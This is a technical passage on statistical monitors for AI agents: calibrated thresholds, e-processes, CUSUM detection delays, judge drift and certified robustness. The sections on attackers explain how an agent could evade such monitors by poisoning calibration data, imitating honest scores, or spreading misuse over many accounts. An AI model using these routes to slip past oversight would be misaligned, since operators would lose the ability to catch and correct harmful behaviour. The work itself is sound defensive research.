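By Ville's inequality, the probability of M ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. Similarly, a gambler who brings $1 to a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, because otherwise quitting at $20 would turn $1 into more than $1 on average. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. In the example, three highs in a row bring M to 27 and trigger the alarm. The limit holds however long the agent runs, so nobody has to fix the number of checks in advance.

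M also has an average of 1 for honest agents whatever law stands in the numerator, as long as p₁ is right. If p₀ describes a kind of misbehaviour that no attacker uses, the false-alarm guarantee is unaffected. A bad choice of p₀ only makes the monitor slower or blind. (When p₀ is right, no other e-process grows faster on average in its logarithm.)

### When the ratio is only an estimate

In practice the operator knows neither law. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step t, which takes the scores so far and estimates the probability f that the run will succeed. Bayes' rule turns this into an estimate of the ratio,

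M̂(t) = ((1 − f)/f) × (π/(1 − π))

where π is the share of successful runs in the training data. Simple logistic regression on a few hundred trajectories was enough in their experiments.

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the estimate, because errors in f can push its average above 1. Suppose the operator in the example believes that honest agents score high on 5% of steps, but the true figure is 10%. Each high score now multiplies the ratio by 6 and each low score by 0.74, so the average factor for an honest agent is 1.26. After ten steps the average is above 10, and a limit derived from an average of 1 no longer applies. *E-valuator* fits each step separately, so its errors needn't compound like this, but its average isn't guaranteed to stay at 1 either.

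Its second variant sets the threshold from data. The operator splits the calibration set, estimates the ratios on one part, and records the highest M̂ that each successful run in the other part reached. The threshold is an upper confidence limit on the (1 − α) quantile of these maxima. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is at most α, however wrong the estimated ratios are. The guarantee comes from exchangeability, as it did for the plain threshold, because the method ranks M̂ like any other score. The density ratio is there to help catch more failures.

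In five of the six datasets tested, AI agents worked on mathematics and question-answering tasks. The agents were Aviary and Octotools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The sixth dataset consisted of online chess games scored by the Stockfish engine. Each experiment used 20% of the data for calibration and 80% for testing, over 50 random splits. The results below are for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, at a target false-alarm rate of 50%. That rate is far too high for a security monitor, but it shows the differences between the methods clearly.

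| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated judge score with a threshold | 61% | 84% |
| *E-valuator*, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |
| *E-valuator*, threshold from data | 48% | 81% |

The recalibrated score exceeded its false-alarm target even though recalibration is supposed to turn scores into accurate probabilities. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. If a judge gives 100 runs a 40% chance of success and 40 of them succeed, it is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that flags every run below 50% will flag all 40 successes.

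The 1/α threshold is too conservative on short runs. On MedQA, a medical dataset where runs averaged 2.4 steps, it flagged only 4.5% of successes at the same 50% target, because it allows for runs of unlimited length. Chess games are much longer, and there the two thresholds performed similarly, except that 1/α exceeded its target when the target was low. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated ratios for long games. That is a problem for agent monitors, which have to handle long runs and low targets. They generally recommend the threshold from data, which seems right for a security monitor.

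### A simpler rival

Schirmer and colleagues question whether density ratios are worth the effort. Their monitor raises an alarm when the raw score first crosses a fixed threshold, which they set with the calibration rules above. They compared it with both variants of *e-valuator* on the same scores and calibration data.

In the mathematics experiment, one model solved 90% of the problems and the other, Mistral-7B, only 26%. The 1/α variant exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral-7B at targets of 5% and 10%, while the other monitors stayed within theirs. *E-valuator* found more of the wrong solutions overall, but the plain threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. On two collections of harmful conversations, every monitor controlled its false-alarm rate. The data-driven variant of *e-valuator* caught the most on one collection and the plain threshold did on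 the other.

The plain threshold and *e-valuator* are nearly equal at detection, but the threshold is simpler and usually quicker. It needs only one number, whereas *e-valuator* fits a model for every step and so needs calibration data that cover runs of every length. I expect accumulation to matter more when misbehaviour is faint and spread over many steps, but these experiments didn't isolate that case.

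The false-alarm guarantee would hold even for a judge that returned random numbers, so it doesn't show that a monitor detects errors well. In a further experiment, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained scorer with the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. Near a 30% false-alarm target, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. The guarantee also doesn't establish that a monitor with a valid threshold will catch an adversary.

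### What an attacker can reach

The guarantee still holds without a dynamics model because a false alarm is, by definition, an alarm on normal behaviour. The attacker's trajectories don't enter the calculation, so they can't raise the false-alarm rate above the promised level. An attacker would have to target the calibration set instead.

An attacker who wants to evade the monitor would add trajectories with high scores to the calibration data. When the threshold is the highest of 999 scores, one malicious trajectory with a score of 0.98 raises the threshold to at least 0.98. False alarms become rarer, so the guarantee still holds, but the monitor loses most of its sensitivity. This can also happen without an attacker, if an agent misbehaved during calibration and nobody noticed.

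To cause false alarms, the attacker would instead fill the set with bland trajectories. Even replacing half of the 999 would only double the average false-alarm rate, to about 0.2%. An attacker with no access to the set might cause more false alarms by changing what honest agents encounter after calibration, for instance by planting alarming text in the web pages they read. The theorem doesn't rule out these extra alarms, because the new trajectories would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones.

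### Noisy judges and biased judges

A model judge can contradict itself, which might seem to undermine any threshold. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for the same pair, and on one task 56% did. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, reduced the inconsistency but didn't end it. These are older models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality. On the median task, only 4% to 6% of verdicts were in the minority.

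*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that the judges were self-consistent but biased. Twelve models scored 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, several times each. One or two readings were enough for a dependable score, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing them by correlation would have shown little difference between them. Averaging repeated readings made scores more stable but not more accurate.

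The two results are consistent, because a judge's noise is easy to see when it chooses between near-equal answers but mostly hidden when it scores essays of mixed quality. Neither noise nor constant bias breaks exchangeability, since both affect the calibration scores in the same way as new scores. The threshold therefore already accounts for a judge that is noisy or 200 points too harsh. The operator only has to calibrate the procedure that will run. A system that asks the judge again after every alarm, or averages three readings, needs a threshold from calibration data that went through the same steps.

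Averaging may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that repeated votes by one model tended to be wrong on the same items. Their errors had a correlation of 0.94 or more for the Qwen3 models and around 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### New versions of the judge

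A bias that changes after calibration is more serious. A strict threshold is far out in the tail of the normal scores, where a small shift in the scores can multiply the false-alarm rate. If those scores were Gaussian, the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be 3.09 standard deviations above their mean. A new version that scored everything half a standard deviation higher would raise the rate to 0.48%, and a shift of one standard deviation would raise it to 1.8%.

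Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found a shift in severity in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The comparisons can't separate changes in a model from changes in the software that serves it, but either would affect an operator. One judge became unavailable during the study when its provider withdrew access.

Yang and colleagues found more stable results for one model family, MiniMax M2. Accuracy on the pairwise tests changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. A threshold might still need to change, though, because an update can raise all of a judge's scores without affecting how well it ranks answers, which is all that pairwise accuracy measures. Such a shift was not the usual pattern in Sunkavalli's data, where agreement with human scores changed along with severity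 in four of the five comparisons.

An operator who knows that the judge has changed only has to re-score the stored calibration trajectories with the new version and set a new threshold from the results. Providers don't always announce changes, so someone has to check for them. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays detected four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

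Such checks can also raise too many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual industry practice as comparing the judge with human labels over a rolling window and running a z-test at the 5% level whenever a new observation arrives. This procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of streams where nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and the chance of at least one false alarm would reach 75% after 27 independent tests. Tests on overlapping windows aren't independent, so reaching 75% takes more of them, but a monitor that runs all day will run enough.

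Li's alternative keeps a fixed set of items with human labels, the anchors, and has the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. Each re-scoring contributes a factor

e = 1 + λ (q − g)

where g is the rescaled gap between the judge's score and the human's, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is a stake chosen before the result is known. A second process with the opposite sign watches for movement in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the running product is an e-process and Ville's inequality limits the false alarms over the whole run. Unlike *e-valuator*, it has no density ratio to estimate. It needs only the average gap, which the operator can compute exactly, and the draws from the anchor set are random because the operator makes them so.

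A change in the product under evaluation can't affect the anchors, so a change in them suggests that the judge has changed. In Li's tests, the method identified an unannounced switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. It correctly attributed the effect of a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit after careful tuning but detected the version change only 8% of the time.

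Li's judges rate product quality, but the same design should work for suspicion scores. It would address only half of the problem, since anchors can't reveal a change in what honest agents do.

### Other tasks and longer sessions

Honest behaviour changes whenever users bring new kinds of work. Suppose 90% of an operator's sessions are programming tasks with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and 10% are system administration with a rate of 0.55%. The overall rate is the promised 0.1%, although administration sessions have more than five times that rate. If administration grows to half of all sessions, the overall rate triples to 0.3%, even though the judge and both kinds of session are unchanged.

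Judges behave differently on different kinds of material. No model in the study by Yang and colleagues was best on all four datasets. Moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset and left it at about 77% on another. Accuracy figures don't directly show how honest agents' scores would shift, but these make a single threshold for all tasks look doubtful. Setting a separate threshold for each type of task would restore the guarantee for that type, but a 0.1% false-alarm rate would require 999 normal trajectories per type. Reusing one agent's threshold for another agent is even riskier than using one threshold across tasks.

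The length of a record also affects its score. In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), judges read records of an agent that paid a user's debts and scored them from 1 to 5. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, honest records started to receive higher scores than malicious ones. Past 50,000 tokens, the average difference between the two was close to zero for a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the separation returned when one model first extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judged only the ledger.

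The researchers lengthened the records by inserting blocks of unrelated email and file searches. For three of the four kinds of violation they tested, this padding made up more than half of the longest records, so the judges may have reacted to an agent that seemed to wander aimlessly rather than to length itself. The experiment used only 20 trajectories for each combination of length and position.

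Suspicion scores that grow with session length don't break the guarantee if the calibration set contains long sessions in the same proportion as deployment, though they do raise the threshold, so the monitor misses more. The guarantee breaks if an operator calibrates on today's sessions and next month's agents work for three times as long, which is fairly likely. *E-valuator* has the same weakness, because once a session runs longer than any in its calibration data, it keeps using the last classifier it could train.

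### Dependence within and between trajectories

Tuning a CUSUM by Markov chain requires residuals that are independent from step to step, but suspicion scores within a trajectory are far from independent. An agent that opens a sensitive file at step 10 may look suspicious for the rest of the session. The calibration methods avoid this problem by treating a whole trajectory as one observation, so its steps can depend on one another in any way.

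If the monitor blocks actions instead of ending the session, but the operator recorded the calibration trajectories without blocking, the guarantee covers only the first alarm in each session. Those trajectories contain no examples of an honest agent trying something else after a blocked action. To cover later alarms, the operator has to calibrate with blocking switched on.

Dependence between trajectories is a bigger problem for the guarantee. Suppose the 999 calibration trajectories came from 20 employees, each with such regular habits that all their sessions get about the same score. The set then holds only 20 independent observations. A newly hired employee has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring above everyone in it, and if they do, nearly every session they start will raise a false alarm. Real users' scores vary more from session to session, but for a monitor that has to work for newcomers,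 the number of different users in the calibration set may matter more than the number of trajectories.

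## Will misbehaviour still be detected in time?

A monitor with few false alarms is useless if it detects misbehaviour only after the damage is done. When the probability distributions of normal and attacked readings are both known, statisticians can calculate the shortest possible detection delay and build a detector that achieves it. A judge that assigns suspicion scores can also detect misbehaviour quickly, but only if the misbehaviour scores roughly as the judge's designers expected. An agent that chooses how to misbehave can delay the alarm until the next false alarm would have occurred anyway, unless someone can show that harmful behaviour must raise the scores.

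### The fastest possible alarm

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of some noisy readings moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, while their standard deviation stays at 1. The change can't be seen in a plot of the readings, but a CUSUM raises an alarm 60 steps after it happens. Halving the CUSUM's threshold would have made it faster, but would also have caused a false alarm at step 112.

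Suppose the readings are independent and follow a distribution f0 until some unknown step and f1 from then on. In its ideal form, the CUSUM accumulates log(f1(x)/f0(x)) over the readings x. The average increment is −KL(f0, f1) before the change, which keeps the CUSUM near zero, and KL(f1, f0) afterwards, which makes it climb.

Gary Lorden studied the worst-case delay in 1971. This is the average wait for an alarm when the change comes at the least convenient step, after the least helpful readings. He considered all detectors whose false alarms are at least γ steps apart on average, and showed that for large γ the smallest possible worst-case delay is about

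log γ / KL(f1, f0)

Page's CUSUM achieves this with a threshold of log γ. George Moustakides later proved that a CUSUM with a suitable threshold is exactly optimal for every γ, not just large ones.

In this formula, each attacked reading adds KL(f1, f0) nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs log γ nats to raise an alarm. The attack that shifted the tank's residuals by 2 cm added 0.5 nats per step. With false alarms 10,000 steps apart, the detector needs 9.21 nats, which takes about 18 steps.

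### When the attack is not the expected one

The CUSUM needs f1 in advance, but the attacker chooses the law. Call the attacker's actual law f′. The logarithm of f1/f0 equals the logarithm of f′/f0 minus the logarithm of f′/f1, so during the attack

average increment = KL(f′, f0) − KL(f′, f1)

*Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) explains that the sum climbs only if the real attack is closer to the attack the designer assumed than to normal behaviour. It gives a similar condition for false alarms when the designer's assumed normal law, f0, is also wrong. The usual limit on false alarms then requires the true normal law to be closer to f0 than to the assumed attack.

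Wu and Yang (2016) prove in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* that the limit on false alarms doesn't change when f0 is right and only f1 is wrong. The error only makes detection slower, and a small error adds little delay. In their simulation, two normally unrelated quantities become correlated, with a coefficient of 0.5. By the formula above, a detector designed for a coefficient of 0.4 takes about 7% longer than the ideal one, and one designed for 0.3 takes about 27% longer.

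An attacker can make the error much larger than that. Say that readings have mean 0 in normal operation, that the designer expects a mean of 1 under attack, and that the variance is always 1. These are the tank's residuals, measured in units of 2 cm. Each reading x adds x − ½ to the sum, so an attacker whose true mean is μ produces an average increment of d = μ − ½. If we treat the sum as a Brownian motion that can't go below zero, the expected time to reach a threshold h is

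(e^(−2dh) + 2dh − 1) / (2d²)

or h² when d is zero. The table uses h = 9.21. Its last column gives the wait under a CUSUM designed for the attacker's actual mean, with equally rare false alarms.

| True mean | Average increment | Expected steps to an alarm | With a CUSUM designed for that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 85 | 55 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 440 | 130 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 4,900 | 730 |
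| 0 (normal) | −0.5 | 20,000 | no attack to detect |

At a mean of 0.5, the sum has no drift and reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation. Below that, it drifts down, and an alarm needs a run of unusually high readings. A CUSUM designed for a mean of 0.3 would detect the attacker at 0.3 in only 130 steps, so most of the 440-step delay comes from the designer's wrong guess about the mean.

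Raising the threshold lengthens the expected delay much more when the mean is low. If the operator doubles the threshold to 18.42 to make false alarms rarer, the delay rises from 16 to 35 steps at a mean of 1, but from 440 to nearly 20,000 steps at a mean of 0.3. The second increase is so large because the delay at that mean grows exponentially with the threshold.

The real waits are longer, because readings arrive one at a time and the sum overshoots its boundaries. The statistician David Siegmund's correction for this moves a boundary outwards by 0.58 standard deviations, and *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums* (2018) applies it to a related problem. Correcting both the threshold and the reset at zero raises the wait of 16 to about 19, the wait of 440 to about 730, and the wait of 20,000 to about 64,000.

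### Designing for the faintest attack

A designer who doesn't know the attack can prepare for the hardest one to detect. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) assumes that the attacker's law belongs to a known set. It builds a CUSUM for the least favourable law, which is roughly the member of the set nearest to normal behaviour. The method works if every other law in the set makes large increments at least as likely as the least favourable law does. Every other attack then raises the sum at least as fast, and no other detector has a smaller worst-case delay over the set.

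In their main example, the attack can have any mean from 0.1 to 3, so the least favourable mean is 0.1. With a false alarm every 1,000 steps, the robust CUSUM takes 243 steps to detect a mean of 0.1 and 21.5 steps to detect a mean of 1. A CUSUM designed for a mean of 1 would detect that mean in 10.5 steps, so preparing for faint attacks roughly doubles the delay for the stronger attack. They also tried a detector that estimates the attack's mean as data arrive, which took 12 steps to detect a mean of 1 and 496 steps to detect a mean of 0.1.

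This guarantee depends on the lower limit of 0.1. If the limit is 0.01, the Brownian approximation gives a worst-case delay of about 820 steps. The same approximation reproduces the simulated values of 243 and 10.5, so it should be fairly accurate here. If the limit is zero, the attack can look exactly like normal behaviour, so the alarm comes only by chance, the delay is the full 1,000 steps, and no detector can do better.

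So for a limit on delay to be useful, every attack considered must differ from normal behaviour by some minimum amount. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) still assume this in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, where the defender chooses between several sensors and each sensor has a least favourable law with a positive divergence from normal. In their example, the faintest sign of an intruder looks almost like background clutter on an old video camera but stands out better on a microphone. They would rank the microphone higher, even though the camera might give the clearer signal in a particular break-in.

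### Where a lower limit can come from

For some machines, the dynamics model sets a lower limit on how much evidence an attack must leave. An attacker who tampers only with the tank's pump commands can't degrade the estimate without leaving evidence, and degrading it further leaves more.

Suppose the operator wants to detect attacks that raise the typical error of the estimate from 1.41 cm to at least 2.26 cm. Any such attack raises the average of the chi-squared statistic g from 1 to at least 1.77. A CUSUM on g with b = 1.31 then climbs by at least 0.46 per step on average, while in normal operation it drifts down by 0.31. A threshold of 43 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 steps apart, and the CUSUM reaches it in roughly 93 steps if the attacker sustains the error. The drift depends only on the average of g, not on the shape of the attack, so an engineer can do this calculation without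 having seen an attack.

The model can also narrow down what an attack looks like. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, monitor a power grid with two Kalman filters, one assuming no attack and the other assuming an attack has begun. False data shift the mean of a meter's readings and jamming increases their variance, so the detector only has to keep estimating which meters are affected and by how much. If the jamming noise is Gaussian and independent across meters, these two kinds of tampering can produce any change in a meter's mean and variance. For other kinds of noise, the researchers add a test of whether the readings still fit their usual distribution.

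A dynamics model doesn't always give a lower limit. The attacker who replaced the tank's sensor readings with predictions plus fresh noise didn't change the distribution of the residuals, so the only alarms during the attack were false alarms that would have happened anyway.

Judges offer no guarantee of timely detection by default, because no equation connects the harm an agent does to the score it receives. In the four-action example, a CUSUM on the judge's scores would catch the agent that uploaded files to an outside server only when it happened to raise a false alarm. The inequality that limits an attacker's harm does not help, because it applies to trajectories, not scores. *E-valuator* has the same difficulty, because its evidence grows fastest only when its assumed distribution for bad runs is correct.

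A misbehaving agent might even score lower than honest ones. If its scores averaged −0.5, the CUSUM in the table would take about 50 million steps to raise an alarm. A second running sum that detects unusually low scores could prevent this, but the agent could then go back to imitating honest scores, and detection would take about as long as the time between false alarms.

An operator could assume a lower limit, for instance that harmful agents score an average of at least 0.3 standard deviations above honest ones at every step. If scores are Gaussian and independent from step to step, this would give a delay of about 130 steps. Tests can support the assumption for the agents tested, but relying on it for every agent requires a claim about the judge's adversarial robustness. This claim is weaker than saying that every harmful trajectory crosses the threshold, but it still needs a proof or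 a very thorough search.

### Delays when nobody is hiding

Learned statistics can be slow even without an adversary. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how soon a detector flags that a language model has started to hallucinate. Itkin used RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people had marked the hallucinations. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 contained at least one hallucination.

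The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, such as the probability the model assigned to it. Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats. If one false alarm is allowed every 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum detection delay of log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

The learned detectors were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one token to the next.

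| Detector | Delay among onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector's delay was about nine times the theoretical minimum, and it missed three quarters of the onsets. The delays in the table leave out those misses, so a detector that catches only the easy cases looks faster than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

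Most of the shortfall came from the score. The network had to compress the 33 measurements into a single number, which supplied only about 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token. That alone would raise the minimum delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the short delays, for which neither standard formula is accurate. The simpler formula assumes that neighbouring scores are independent, but they are strongly correlated. The formula that corrects for this predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, far too many, because it assumes that detection takes much longer than the roughly 22 tokens over which the scores stay correlated.

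Rescaling the score did not change how much evidence it supplied, and the best reshaping recovered only 12% more. Itkin also added a measure of whether the model contradicted itself when asked again. This supplied an estimated 0.83 nats of new information but did not make the trained detector any faster. The score therefore lost a lot of information, and the loss was hard to reverse even with extra evidence.

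These results come from one researcher and one collection of texts. The figure of 1.3 tokens is rough, because a different estimate of the divergence gives 1.6 and Lorden's formula is meant for false alarms much rarer than one in 100 tokens. That rate would be intolerable for an agent monitor, since a 20,000-token transcript would set off about 200 false alarms. A stricter threshold would presumably miss even more. Also, a model that hallucinates isn't trying to avoid the detector.

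### How fast the damage comes

Whether a detection delay is acceptable depends on how much harm can happen during it. Control engineers can often calculate this from the system's dynamics. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) uses reachable sets to estimate the shortest time in which an undetected attacker could make the plant unsafe, so that the operator can be warned before then. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) looks for the most harmful stealthy attack. One of its measures of harm is the probability that a critical quantity leaves its safe range.

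*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares detectors against an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold, and who designs a new undetected attack whenever the threshold changes. The usual plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate doesn't help here, because the detection rate is always zero. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause against the expected time between false alarms, which they measure by running the plant normally and counting alarms. A better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

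Experiments in a water-treatment testbed gave them good reason to want a new measure. A simple linear model with a CUSUM-like test detected every attack they launched on the water's acidity. But when the attacker adapted to the detector, even a more detailed linear model could not keep the pH above 5, the level below which acid damages the plant's membranes and pipes. The attacker reached that level in less than three minutes with this model and in more than five with the best nonlinear model, which delayed the damage but could not prevent it.

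By this measure, a test with memory also did better than one that judged each reading separately. In another part of the testbed, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The test with memory prevented a spill while raising a false alarm only about once every 170 minutes. The test without memory could prevent a spill only with a threshold so low that false alarms were very frequent.

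A version of the plot for agents would need both axes. The horizontal axis is easy to measure, since the operator can count false alarms in honest traffic. At 10,000 sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session, there would be a false alarm about every 2.4 hours.

The vertical axis is much harder to work out. Somebody has to choose a measure of harm, such as dollars lost or customer records exposed per hour, and find the most harmful behaviour that goes undetected at each threshold. For a CUSUM on a plant's readings, this is a short calculation in which the attacker brings the sum up to the threshold and then holds each reading b away from its prediction. When the monitor is a judge, people or other models have to search for such behaviour, and the worst they find is only a lower limit on the possible harm. The plot could still help an operator choose between two monitors, provided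 the search was equally thorough for both.

Agents can also cause harm faster than it develops in most plants. Urbina and colleagues observe that attacks on information systems mostly either succeed or fail, whereas an attack on a plant can cause any amount of damage in between. An agent can delete a database with one command, while a tank takes minutes to overflow. Gathering evidence over many steps doesn't help if the first harmful step does all the damage, so the judge has to recognise that step before it runs.

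If misbehaviour has to be caught at its first step, the best detector compares the likelihood ratio of each reading with a threshold and ignores earlier readings. According to Xie and colleagues, this test has the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it occurs, for a given rate of false alarms. Even so, if false alarms occur once in 10,000 steps and a harmful action scores one standard deviation above the average for honest actions, the test catches it only 0.3% of the time. The action would have to score five standard deviations above the average to be caught 90% of the time.

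### Harm spread over many accounts

Even if a monitor limited the harm in each session, it would not limit the total harm, because someone could spread the work over many accounts. If 100 accounts each supplied 0.1 nats of evidence, their combined 10 nats would exceed the 9.21 needed for a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, but no single account would come near that threshold.

Knowing which accounts to add up is difficult. There are about e^1018 ways to choose 100 accounts from a million, and the simplest way to allow for all of them would raise the required evidence to more than 1,000 nats. A monitor therefore needs some other reason to group accounts, such as similar requests.

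In 2026, researchers built a monitor that works along these lines. It groups similar transcripts as they arrive and collects weak signs of misuse across accounts. It rarely passes a group to a language model, which determines whether the accounts are part of the same misuse. In simulated data-centre traffic, it caught distributed attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors, before the attacks reached their most harmful stages, though this advantage narrowed as the amount of innocent traffic grew very large. The delay was negligible for about 99% of users' traffic. This shows that sessions with low individual scores can contain enough evidence to detect misuse when a monitor analyses them together.

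## How much robustness can be proved for a learned detector?

A judge comes with no guarantee about missed attacks unless it flags every harmful trajectory the agent could produce. Researchers in image recognition have worked for more than a decade on a smaller version of this problem. They study adversarial images, which an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough that a neural network misclassifies them. They can now prove that certain classifiers' outputs won't change if the alterations are small enough. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they cover only a small part of what an agent can do.

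### Ten detectors that failed

By 2017 nobody had found a way to classify adversarial images reliably, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors and evaded them all.

One detector was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly against the extended network, and every attempt succeeded. The alterations had to be only about 10% larger than against a network with no defence. A separate detection network, which had caught 98%, failed in the same way.

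Many of the defences had looked better than they were because they had been tested against weak attacks. To fool both a classifier and a detector, an attacker has to combine the two aims into one quantity and optimize it. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to combine them often failed where a better-designed attack succeeded. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, and there is no reason to think language-model judges are an exception.

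### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to distrust such detectors. It defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε of the original. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, even though being allowed to reject altered images seems much easier than always having to label them correctly.

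The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the image received. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has altered the original by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original. The detector never accepts an image with the wrong label within that distance, so the label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

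The search takes far too much computation for this classifier to be practical, but building it requires no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. An implausibly good detector therefore implies an implausibly good classifier, and researchers know fairly well how good robust classifiers are.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For example, the results for one detector of altered colour photographs implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Most of the designers had tested only attacks that didn't adapt to the detector, which is probably why their results were too good.

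These results do not rule out robust detectors. People easily recognize slightly altered images, so a robust classifier presumably can exist, and unlimited computation might help more than researchers expect. The proof also applies only to distance measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr points out that attacks that cover part of an image with a patch are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed, which does not satisfy this inequality.

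The number of edits between two texts satisfies the triangle inequality, so the argument applies to a judge that can refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose that, after any ten edits to a transcript, the judge either gives the right verdict or refers the case. Then one could in principle build a judge that never refers a case and is right after any five edits. The option to refer therefore about doubles the number of edits a judge can handle, which is useful but doesn't solve the problem.

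### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. One way to get a certificate is to analyse the network's arithmetic exactly, but by 2019 this had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal activations. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) improved a method that works for classifiers of any size or design. The method makes many copies of the input image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

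To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose there are two classes and a noisy copy of the original gets answer A with probability p. An attacker now shifts the image by a vector δ of length |δ|, which also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. How far p falls depends on which images the underlying classifier assigns to A. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. After the shift, the probability of A is still at least

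Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

This is above ½, so A remains the most common answer, as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top answer and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The certified radius is then

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A shift of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. At worst, it would lower the share of copies that get answer A from 99% to 63%. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

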